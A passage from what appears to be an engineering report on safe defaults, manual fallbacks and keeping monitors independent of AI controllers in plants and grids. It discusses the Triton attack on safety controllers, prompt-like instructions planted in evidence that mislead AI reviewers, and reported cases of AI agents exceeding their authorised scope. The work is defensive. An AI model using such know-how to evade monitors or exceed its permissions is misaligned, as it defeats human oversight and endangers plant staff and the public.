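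Probabilities are a poor guide if someone can trigger the default on purpose. Athar and colleagues point out that traditional fail-safe design deals with random, independent faults, whereas an attacker can coordinate several failures. In 2023, attackers reportedly halted trains in Poland with radio stop commands that the railway's equipment accepted without authenticating the sender. The trains stopped as their designers intended, which let the attackers disrupt the railway. A designer should therefore ask how much harm an attacker could do by triggering the default repeatedly. For the original tank, the harm is lost production. If the tank cools a reactor, an attacker who can repeatedly close the inlet may be able to cause an accident.

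### When many units take the default at once

A fallback that is safe for one car can cause harm when hundreds of cars use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and vehicles waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the vehicles to its depots in waves. It does not say how many vehicles were held up or for how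 long.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 1,000 vehicles each ask once an hour, about 17 requests arrive every minute and there is hardly any wait. If each vehicle asks once every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive every minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 vehicles are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. These figures are invented, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, which would make remote confirmation less reliable.

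Waiting for confirmation was a cautious choice for each vehicle, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller outages. The company has since given its vehicles more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces confirmation requests but also gives up some of the caution they provided. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular vehicles first. That is difficult if the operator's systems treat each vehicle as independent. Axios warns that hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire.

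The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how protective actions can make one another more likely, although it was not an AI failure. Experts from unaffected grid operators led the investigation for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found no single cause and describes several factors that together let the voltage rise too far. ENTSO-E's chair said that nothing in the findings pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

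A generator usually disconnects automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage to its equipment. But many of the Spanish generators were also holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so when one disconnected, the voltage rose for the others. Generators supplying 355 MW tripped in Granada at 12:32:57, followed by 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada trip, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

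A simple model explains why such a cascade can stop early or run to the end. Suppose that for every megawatt that disconnects, the rise in voltage makes another *k* megawatts disconnect. If *k* is below 1, an initial loss of 100 MW ends in a total loss of

$$\frac{100}{1-k}\ \text{MW}$$

which is 200 MW if *k* is 0.5 and 1,000 MW if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the cascade continues until something else stops it or there is nothing left to disconnect. The real grid was more complicated, but the model shows why small changes to protection settings can matter so much.

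In Spain, the upper limit for normal voltage on the main grid was 435 kilovolts, and generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440, which left little room between normal operation and disconnection (Meyer-Tien, *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*). ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose.

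The other safeguards were too slow or of the wrong kind. Spanish operators connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to add the rest. Automatic systems disconnected customers to rebalance the grid, but ENTSO-E reports that this could not stop a blackout caused by excessive voltage. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

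Generators can't stay connected at every voltage, because serious damage could keep them out of service for months. A better default is to ride through a short rise in voltage, absorb more reactive power if possible, and disconnect only when they are about to be damaged. AI controllers could create a similar problem if one supplier installed the same model in hundreds of plants, because a single unusual reading or faulty update could make them all shut down within the same second.

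Testing has to cover single units and groups of units. On the tank, technicians can disconnect the level signal at 5 m and check what the valve does. Nobody can test a national blackout that way, so engineers have to simulate many units losing the same signal together, and include the staff, roads or power lines the units share. They can then vary the thresholds and restart times between units so they don't all act at once.

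### Stopping safely or locking down

A fail-secure default can remove the means of reaching a safe state. In *Beyond the IT Checklist*, a George Mason University study, Jablonski, Wells and colleagues (2026) argue that standard security measures often conflict with the safety of physical equipment. They list cases from other sources in which a security measure created a physical risk, including two that concern lockouts and doors.

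The lockout case involves KNX, a standard for building controls. Jablonski and colleagues write that restrictive lockouts denied operators access to these controls during emergencies in 2023. But the advisory they cite, CISA's *KNX Protocol*, describes how an attacker can exploit the lockout mechanism to shut users out of a device, possibly with no way to reset it. This makes the case weaker evidence about emergencies, though it better supports the claim that attackers can use a lockout against a device's owner. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited flaws on 15 July 2026, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2023-4346*, an entry in a public database of software flaws.

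In the door case, electronic latches on Tesla cars failed during battery fires, trapping people inside and delaying rescuers. Jablonski and colleagues link 15 deaths to such failures, a figure from a December 2025 news report on crashes in which the doors would not open. The figure does not show how many of the victims would have survived if the doors had worked. Jablonski and colleagues treat the latches as a fail-secure default against theft, although a latch can also stay shut and trap people simply because it has lost power.

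In two other examples, automatic software updates forced unplanned downtime on a control system, and encryption added delays longer than the 100 milliseconds some safety loops allow. Whether a security measure is dangerous can depend on the plant. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to the tank, whose level rises by at most 2 mm in that time, but it could be dangerous in a fast machine.

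Fire exits already solve part of this problem. They are locked from the outside, but anyone inside can open them by pushing a bar, so they keep out intruders without trapping people. The tank's wired stop button works the same way, because no lockout affects it. If the tank cools a reactor, the button should move the valve to the small fixed opening instead of closing it.

A safe state isn't always available, so the designer also needs an order of priority. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that preserving human life must come first when an asset cannot operate safely during a cyber incident. The owner is responsible for deciding whether it can. Putting life first is a sound principle, but it doesn't settle what to do when both choices put people at risk, such as when locking out an intruder also locks out the only operator.

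A controller that runs both the equipment and the network faces a conflict between security and safety. Suppose the tank is at 8.5 m with the inlet fully open, and the operator mistypes a password three times while trying to take control. To the network side, this looks like an attack, and the usual response is to lock the account for five minutes. But the tank will overflow in 75 seconds unless something closes the inlet. If the AI controller weighs security against safety at that moment, the outcome depends on a trade-off it learned in training, and perhaps on evidence that an attacker has planted. If it instead follows a rule that engineers wrote beforehand, they can examine and test that rule.

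In *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026) propose a method for writing such rules. They start from "zero trust", a security approach in which a system checks every request, even one from inside the network. They argue that the most restrictive response is not necessarily the safest in a plant, because cutting off a suspicious device can also remove a measurement or a control that the plant needs. In an office, by contrast, refusing a doubtful request is usually the cautious choice.

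Their framework separates what a device can show to people, how much its data can influence automatic decisions, and what it can change. It has five levels of access, which could work like this for a suspicious workstation in the tank's control room:

| Level | What the workstation could do |
|---|---|
| Full | See everything and change the target level as usual |
| Guarded | Change the target only between 5 m and 7 m |
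| Observation-only | Show the level, but change nothing |
| Safe-local | Change nothing, while a simple controller beside the tank holds the level |
| Isolated | Connect only for checks and repair |

When a device becomes suspicious, the software first rejects any response that breaks a fixed condition, such as "someone must always be able to close the inlet". It then ranks the remaining responses by their total cost:

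$$\lambda_1 R_{\text{cyber}} + \lambda_2 C_{\text{operation}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{response}} + \lambda_4 C_{\text{switching}}$$

The four terms are the remaining risk of attack, the loss of performance, the physical harm the response could cause, and the penalty for changing levels. The λ values are weights that the owner sets. Isolating the inlet valve would score low on physical harm when the valve is shut and high when it is open at 8.5 m. A response that breaks a fixed condition is ruled out, whatever its scores. If no response meets every fixed condition, the system uses a fallback that its designers declared in advance.

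Lotto and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated 30-bus power grid and confirmed that restricting commands can itself cause physical harm in the simulation. They do not claim that the framework guarantees safety or consistently improves control. People must still use their judgement to choose the weights, and an incorrect model of the plant would produce an incorrect ranking.

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026) suggests a simpler safeguard to use alongside this. Engineers list every permitted security action before deployment, and a separate shield blocks any action that breaks a fixed rule, even if the learned software recommends it. One rule forbids changing the network's zones during an emergency without prior approval, and another forbids blocking commands during a safety-critical recovery. In the tank example, these rules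 would prevent the AI controller from cutting off the valve while the operator is trying to close it.

### Switching the AI off and running without it

*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, distinguishes human override, the ability to switch the AI off, from operational fallback, the ability to run the plant without it. An organisation may have a working off switch but be unable to use it because nobody has practised the manual procedure or the other sources of information have disappeared.

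On the tank, switching off the AI controller also switches off the service that manages logins. If logging in to the conventional controller depends on that service, nobody can use the controller, and staff may discover this only when they first try to work without the AI. The plant therefore needs local accounts that work when the AI is off, and someone has to check them regularly.

US policy does little to require a safe fallback state. Jablonski and colleagues classified 292 policy documents from 2000 to 2025 and found only eight obligations on recovery for physical systems. Seven covered reporting and coordination, and the eighth covered keeping audit logs. None required an operator to build a system that could reach a safe state by itself after losing its digital controls. Some engineering standards do require that, but they bind only operators whose regulator refers to them.

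The count is limited because the researchers did the coding themselves and defence documents are overrepresented in the collection. Each provision could be assigned to only one phase, so some requirements for a safe state are counted under withstanding an attack instead of recovery. The count also covers only written provisions, and some plants may do more than the rules require.

A plant that wants to run without its AI controller has to maintain four things:

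- **Conventional controls.** The tank needs a simple level controller, a valve that people can move by hand, and spare parts for both. Jablonski and colleagues recommend non-digital fallbacks, such as mechanical interlocks.
- **Staff.** One extra operator on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays and fall ill.
- **Data.** Besides the separate level gauge, operators need the valve position and the current safety limits from sources outside the AI, including a printed copy of the settings.
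- **Rehearsed procedures.** Besides limiting the loss of skill, drills with the AI off should last long enough for staff to find out when they get tired or run short of supplies.

In the standard grades of train automation that Athar and colleagues describe, staff still handle emergencies and degraded operation on driverless trains. The system handles them only at the highest grade, where there are no staff on board.

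Whether the fallback is worth its cost depends on whether stopping is safe. Suppose a stopped tank costs the owner $100,000 a day, running it by hand costs $20,000 a day in lost output, and maintaining the fallback costs $400,000 a year. The fallback saves $80,000 for each day without the AI, so it pays for itself if the AI is out of service for more than

$$\frac{400{,}000}{80{,}000} = 5\ \text{days a year}$$

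An owner who expects one such day a year could reasonably close the inlet and wait. A hospital or a grid operator can't do the same, because stopping would endanger people. Jablonski and colleagues call the extra cost of resilient design a "safety premium". They expect the market to neglect it, so they want the US government to subsidise it.

Mail & Guardian proposes reducing an AI system's permissions step by step as its reliability becomes doubtful, so the plant need not lose all the AI's functions at once. On the tank, if two level sensors disagreed, the AI controller could first be stopped from moving the valve but still make recommendations. If the doubts grew, operators would see only the raw measurements. The trigger should come from outside the AI, because a badly calibrated controller may be most confident when it is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure,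 likewise recommends that AI authority in high-risk uses be limited, observable and reversible.

Returning control to the AI should take longer than removing it. Repairing a sensor may restore the controller's data, but it doesn't show that the controller is working properly. An engineer should first find the cause of the failure, then have the AI only make recommendations for a few days while operators run the tank and compare those recommendations with their own decisions. If nobody finds the cause, the tank may have to stay on conventional control for months, so the fallback has to be good enough for long-term use.

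## Whether the monitor can stay independent of the controller

A fallback is only useful if whatever disabled the AI controller has left the fallback and its monitor working. The earlier accident-rate example assumed this. The AI controller made a dangerous error once in 10 years, the protection layer failed once in 100 demands, and the tank overflowed once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that 5% of control errors also disable the protection, for example because both depend on one sensor. The rate becomes

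$$0.1 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01) \approx 0.006\ \text{accidents a year}$$

or one in about 170 years, which is six times worse. These figures are illustrative. In general, if a share *β* of control errors also disables the protection, and the protection fails on a fraction *p* of the remaining demands, the rate is

$$0.1 \times \left(\beta + (1-\beta)\,p\right)$$

| Control errors that also disable the protection | Other demands on which it fails | Years per accident |
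|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 100 | 170 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 196 |
| 5% | Never | 200 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 910 |

With 5% sharing, a perfect monitor adds only 30 years to the time between overflows, because it still fails whenever the shared cause occurs. Cutting the sharing to 1% while keeping the original monitor adds about 330 years. The owner in the earlier example who would accept one overflow in 5,000 years could reach that target only if *β* was below 0.2%, even with a perfect monitor.

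Nobody can measure *β* directly on a plant like this. Showing with 95% confidence that *β* is below 1% would require about 300 control errors with the protection working each time, and one tank would take 3,000 years to produce that many. Engineers therefore have to look for the shared causes one by one.

### What the two may share

For the tank, the search could produce this list:

| Shared item | How it defeats the monitor | How to remove the sharing | Cost |
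|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | It sticks at 5 m, and both act on 5 m | A different type of sensor on its own wire | Another instrument to calibrate |
| Power | A power cut stops both while the inlet is open | A separate supply, or valves that close by spring | Batteries to maintain, or a shutdown at every power cut |
| Computer | The AI software uses all the processing time, so the monitor runs late | A separate computer | More hardware and spare parts |
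| Network | A flood of traffic blocks the monitor's readings and commands | Dedicated wires | Cabling, and less convenient access |
| Software supplier | One faulty update reaches both | Another supplier, or a monitor with no software | A second contract and set of skills |
| Maintenance staff | A technician sets both sensors with the same faulty gauge | Different people and test equipment | More working hours |
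| Training data | Neither model has met a blocked outlet | A fixed limit, or separately collected data | Cruder protection, or expensive data |
| Design assumptions | Both assume a rise of 2 cm a second, but a new pump makes it 3 | A separate team that derives the limits and rechecks them | Engineers' time and slower changes |

The controller and the protection layer can safely share some components. For example, they can use the same power supply if springs close both of the tank's valves when the power fails, because that stops the inflow. On the tank that cools a reactor, a power failure would also stop the cooling, so that tank needs a second supply.

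Buying the monitor from a second supplier may separate it from the controller less than the contract implies. Adelard expects off-the-shelf products to contain more and more code written by language models. Two competing companies could sell equipment with the same mistake because both used the same model. A float switch avoids this problem because it contains no code.

Design assumptions are the hardest thing to separate between the monitor and the controller. Engineers can buy a second sensor without knowing how the existing one might fail, but they can't independently check an assumption that nobody has noticed.

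### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers placed malware called Triton on the safety controllers that served as the protection layer of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the office network through the plant network to the safety system, and struck in June and again in August. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that they wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal, and notes that the allegations are unproven.

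The attackers could reach the protection layer because it had a network connection. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the security company Dragos, explains that many plants put safety and ordinary control on one network. This saves wiring and lets operators see safety data on their usual displays, but it also lets an intruder on the control network attack the safety controllers directly. In Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the attack, said that the plant's network was secure on paper but that the boundary between office and plant was badly configured.

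Like some ordinary PLCs, the controllers also had a physical key switch that can block new programs. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the attackers found some controllers would accept new code only after someone turned the key. Staff had left others in "program" mode, and the attackers used one of those.

The plant's fail-safe default exposed the intrusion. Each safety controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the output. The security firm FireEye, quoted in CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems*, found that the controllers began a safe shutdown when the code in the redundant processors failed a validation check. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The plant was therefore partly lucky, since a check that compares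 the processors might not detect malicious code that is identical on all three.

Staff also misread the first warning. After the June shutdown, the plant suspected an equipment fault and sent one system's processors to the manufacturer, Schneider Electric. Schneider says that disconnecting them from power had cleared their memory, so its laboratory found no fault and returned them. Gutmanis blames Schneider for an inadequate investigation, while Schneider replies that the customer had not suspected an attack and that its own staff were not on site. The attackers had two more months, and in August the malware affected six controllers. After an unexplained trip, staff should copy a controller's memory before switching it off, to preserve any evidence of an attack.

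No explosion or toxic release occurred. ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), by the US government's team for industrial control security, explains that a weakened safety system does not make a working process misbehave. Harm requires a control failure at the same time. If someone secretly disabled the tank's level switch for two months, the chance that an ordinary control error would cause an overflow in that period would be

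$$0.1 \times \frac{2}{12} \approx 1.7\%$$

which is a hundred times the usual chance. An attacker who also held the AI controller would not have to wait for an error.

### What the key switch could and could not prevent

Dragos and ICS-CERT agree that a safety controller with its key in the "run" position cannot be reprogrammed, so that setting would probably have stopped this attack at the affected controllers. But the protection lasts only while the key stays in that position, and plants whose processes change often must frequently reprogram their safety systems. ICS-CERT also found that once Triton was in a controller's memory, attackers on the safety network could communicate with it regardless of the key's position.

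Digital signatures on new programs are a weaker barrier than a physical key, which an attacker cannot turn remotely. ICS-CERT warned that an attacker who controls the engineers' workstation could use the credentials stored on it.

The FBI recommends checking the keys regularly and showing an alarm on the operators' display whenever a safety controller is in program mode. On the tank, that alarm needs its own wire and lamp, like the lamp that shows who is in control.

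Separating the networks has greater drawbacks. Dragos describes plants that put a "read-only" firewall in front of the safety system, which lets data out but blocks changes, so an engineer has to walk to the safety workstation to alter a program, though this should be rare. A data diode is stricter, and a completely separate safety network is stricter still. With a separate network, though, the plant can't use valuable safety readings for ordinary control.

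That loss may be an advantage for the tank. Suppose a diode sends the safety sensor's reading to the AI controller, which uses it to regulate the level. The diode blocks commands from travelling back, but if the sensor sticks at 5 m, the controller will overfill the tank and the protection layer won't react. Both fail together even though the network link is secure. The controller can safely compare the safety reading with its own and raise an alarm when they differ, as long as it doesn't use the safety reading to regulate the level.

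### When the controller runs the monitor's network

If the monitor gets its readings over the network that the AI controller manages, the controller can disable it by mistake, just as it could delay an alarm or lock out the operator. During a suspected attack, the controller might cut the monitor's network capacity, cancel its login or move it to an isolated zone.

Engineers can program the monitor to close the inlet if no reading arrives for two seconds, during which the level rises by at most 4 cm. Late readings are more dangerous than missing ones. If messages keep arriving but are 30 seconds old, the true level may be 0.6 m higher than the reading. A monitor set to trip at 9.4 m would then start closing the inlet when the level was already at the rim. The sensor therefore has to timestamp each reading, using a clock that the AI controller cannot set.

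Attackers can trigger this default on purpose, as they can any other. Dragos considers a plant shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a safety system, because causing one requires much less knowledge of the process than causing physical damage. For the tank that cools a reactor, the default would again be the small fixed opening.

Keeping the monitor off the network altogether is simpler. Any permissions that remain shared must be enforced outside the AI. Instructing the controller to leave the monitor alone is not enough, because OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during tests.

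### Diversity and defence in depth

Even if the monitor shares no parts with the controller, both may perform poorly in the same situations. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines whether using different AI systems can solve this problem. Like other supporters of automatic protection, Bloomfield and Rushby would trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems, which they call guards.

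If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to assume independence, because no feasible amount of testing could confirm it. They also see little reason to expect it, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and rare difficult cases do not seem to run out as developers deal with more of them. They cite the Cruise accident and ask whether any training set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels.

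A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one situation in 100 is hard, and that each of two AI systems fails in 90% of hard situations but in only 0.1% of the others. Each then fails about 1% of the time overall. If their failures are otherwise unrelated, both fail together with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.9^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.0081$$

Multiplying the two overall failure rates would have given 0.0001, about 80 times too low. The systems in this example share no hardware, supplier or data.

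Bloomfield and Rushby separate perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, from action, which uses that model to choose what to do. Conventional software can often check an action, but the check is useless if the model is faulty, just as the tank's safety filter would do nothing if its level sensor stuck at 5 m. Giving the guard its own AI perception does not solve this unless something compares the two models, because the guard's model may be the wrong one. Merging several kinds of perception into one model is better, but Bloomfield and Rushby think it still gives only weak assurance.

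Bloomfield and Rushby do find a use for diversity in defence in depth. Nuclear plants usually have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system alone, but the limitation system is still worth having because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. Bloomfield and Rushby would allow AI in the limitation system, as long as a conventional guard backs it up.

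On the tank, a second AI could watch for trouble while the liquid is still well below the level switch. If it catches 7 control errors in 10, the switch has to act 0.03 times a year instead of 0.1. By Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning, the owner should claim only the fewer shutdowns, and not a fall in the accident rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 a year, because the 3 errors that get through may be the ones that the switch also handles badly.

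The approach is harder to apply where no simple guard covers the danger. Emergency braking does not prevent every kind of car accident, and braking hard can be the wrong response. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several simple guards for different driving situations, with a detector that selects the right one. All the guards would then depend on the detector, so it would need the same high level of assurance. They also suggest changing the task, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle its own track.

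### A second AI as the monitor

A second AI is most useful where engineers cannot write the limit as a formula. For example, a rule against relying on implausible maintenance notes requires a judgment about what is plausible. Many network decisions also require judgment. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent that tries to fix a failed database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. Fixed rules let the command through because it is valid and the agent has permission to give it. A reviewer given the agent's task could reject it.

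He and Yu built a prototype in which AI reviewers with different underlying models and roles vote on each proposed change. The reviewers can only read data. Only a separate gate can carry out a change, after checking the votes. In a test of 500 scenarios involving cloud systems, databases and access rights, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3%.

That is a large improvement, but He and Yu tested their own prototype and left ambiguous scenarios, where a plant would most need good judgement, out of the safety results. The median review took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. At the maximum rate, the tank level rises about 8 cm in 4.12 seconds. That delay is acceptable for a change to the target level or the network but too long in the last few seconds before a trip.

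The benefit of a panel depends on how far its members err together. If two reviewers each approve a fraction *p* of unsafe changes and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both approve

$$p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p)$$

With *p* at 18.5%, this gives:

| Correlation between their errors | Unsafe changes that both approve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.0% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% |
| 1 | 18.5% |

When the correlation between the two reviewers is 0.8, the second removes only about a sixth of the unsafe approvals. Unless better evidence exists, He and Yu treat reviewers from the same model family as highly correlated, with a correlation of up to 1.

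### Measured errors that models share

Recent measurements suggest that buying the controller and monitor models from different companies is not enough to make them independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same developer or basic architecture. In one dataset, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors, so a plant that chose the two best models available might get two that fail together.

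*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as causes. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share mistakes, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Some of the models may also have seen the answers in training.

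A smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), put 46 difficult science questions to GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. All four got six of them wrong. The models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared, so a plant could not detect these errors from the models' stated confidence. The tendency to choose the same wrong answer was not statistically significant, because there were only 12 shared errors to compare.

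All these measurements concern language models that answer questions, so they apply most directly to a plant that uses language models to review maintenance notes or network changes. They are weaker evidence about a plant where one small network regulates inflow and another looks for odd valve movements, since those two networks may have little in common.

Reviewers can also fail together because they read the same material. In He and Yu's design, the agent that proposes a change compiles the evidence for it. He and Yu note that instructions planted in this evidence could mislead the reviewers too. The false note about the tank's level sensor could deceive the AI controller and then its reviewer. The reviewer should therefore get the level from a separate gauge and the repair history from the technician's own records.

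A second AI is safest if it can restrict the controller but never give it more freedom. It could lower the target, close the inlet or call the operator, but its approval could not raise a limit or delay the trip. On the original tank, its mistakes would reduce production but not cause a spill. If any member of a panel can block a change, needless refusals add up. Five reviewers that each independently reject 5% of safe changes would together block about 23% of them.

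### Testing for independence

Engineers can test whether the monitor shares parts with the controller by disabling each part the controller relies on and checking whether the monitor still acts. On the tank, they could hold the real level at 5 m and lift the level switch's float by hand, as if the tank were nearly full. The shut-off valve should close within the 25-second limit calculated earlier. They then repeat the test, disabling one thing each time: the controller's level sensor, its power, its computer, the network and the login service.

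The test should confirm that the float switch closes the valve. If cutting the power makes a spring close it before anyone lifts the float, the test checks the spring but not the switch. Staff should record when the valve moved as well as whether it did. They should also test with the controller's computer overloaded, because a monitor that shares that computer may pass when the AI software is off but respond too late when the software is busy.

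Nobody can unplug a supplier, a technician or an assumption, so these need deliberate errors on a test bench or in a simulator:

- **Software supplier.** Install a faulty update on a spare controller and check whether the same update route reaches the monitor.
- **Maintenance staff.** Give one technician a test gauge that reads wrongly and see whether the next check finds the error.
- **Training data.** Give the controller and an AI monitor the same recorded cases, including blocked outlets, and count how often both are wrong.
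- **Design assumptions.** Raise the maximum fill rate in the simulator to 3 cm a second and see whether the trip at 9.4 m is still early enough. It is not, as the earlier calculation with a larger pump showed.

For the tank, the count for the training data should be expressed as the share of the controller's errors that the monitor misses. If the controller is wrong in 40 recorded cases and the monitor misses 10 of them, the share is 25%, however well the monitor does when the controller is right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a different denominator, which suits a comparison of models. It takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer.

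These tests can find only the sharing that somebody thought to look for, and their results can go out of date. Dragos notes that safety systems often have more connections to other equipment than their operators know about, because someone wanted convenient access to the data. Staff should therefore trace the monitor's cables and repeat the tests after every change to the equipment around it.
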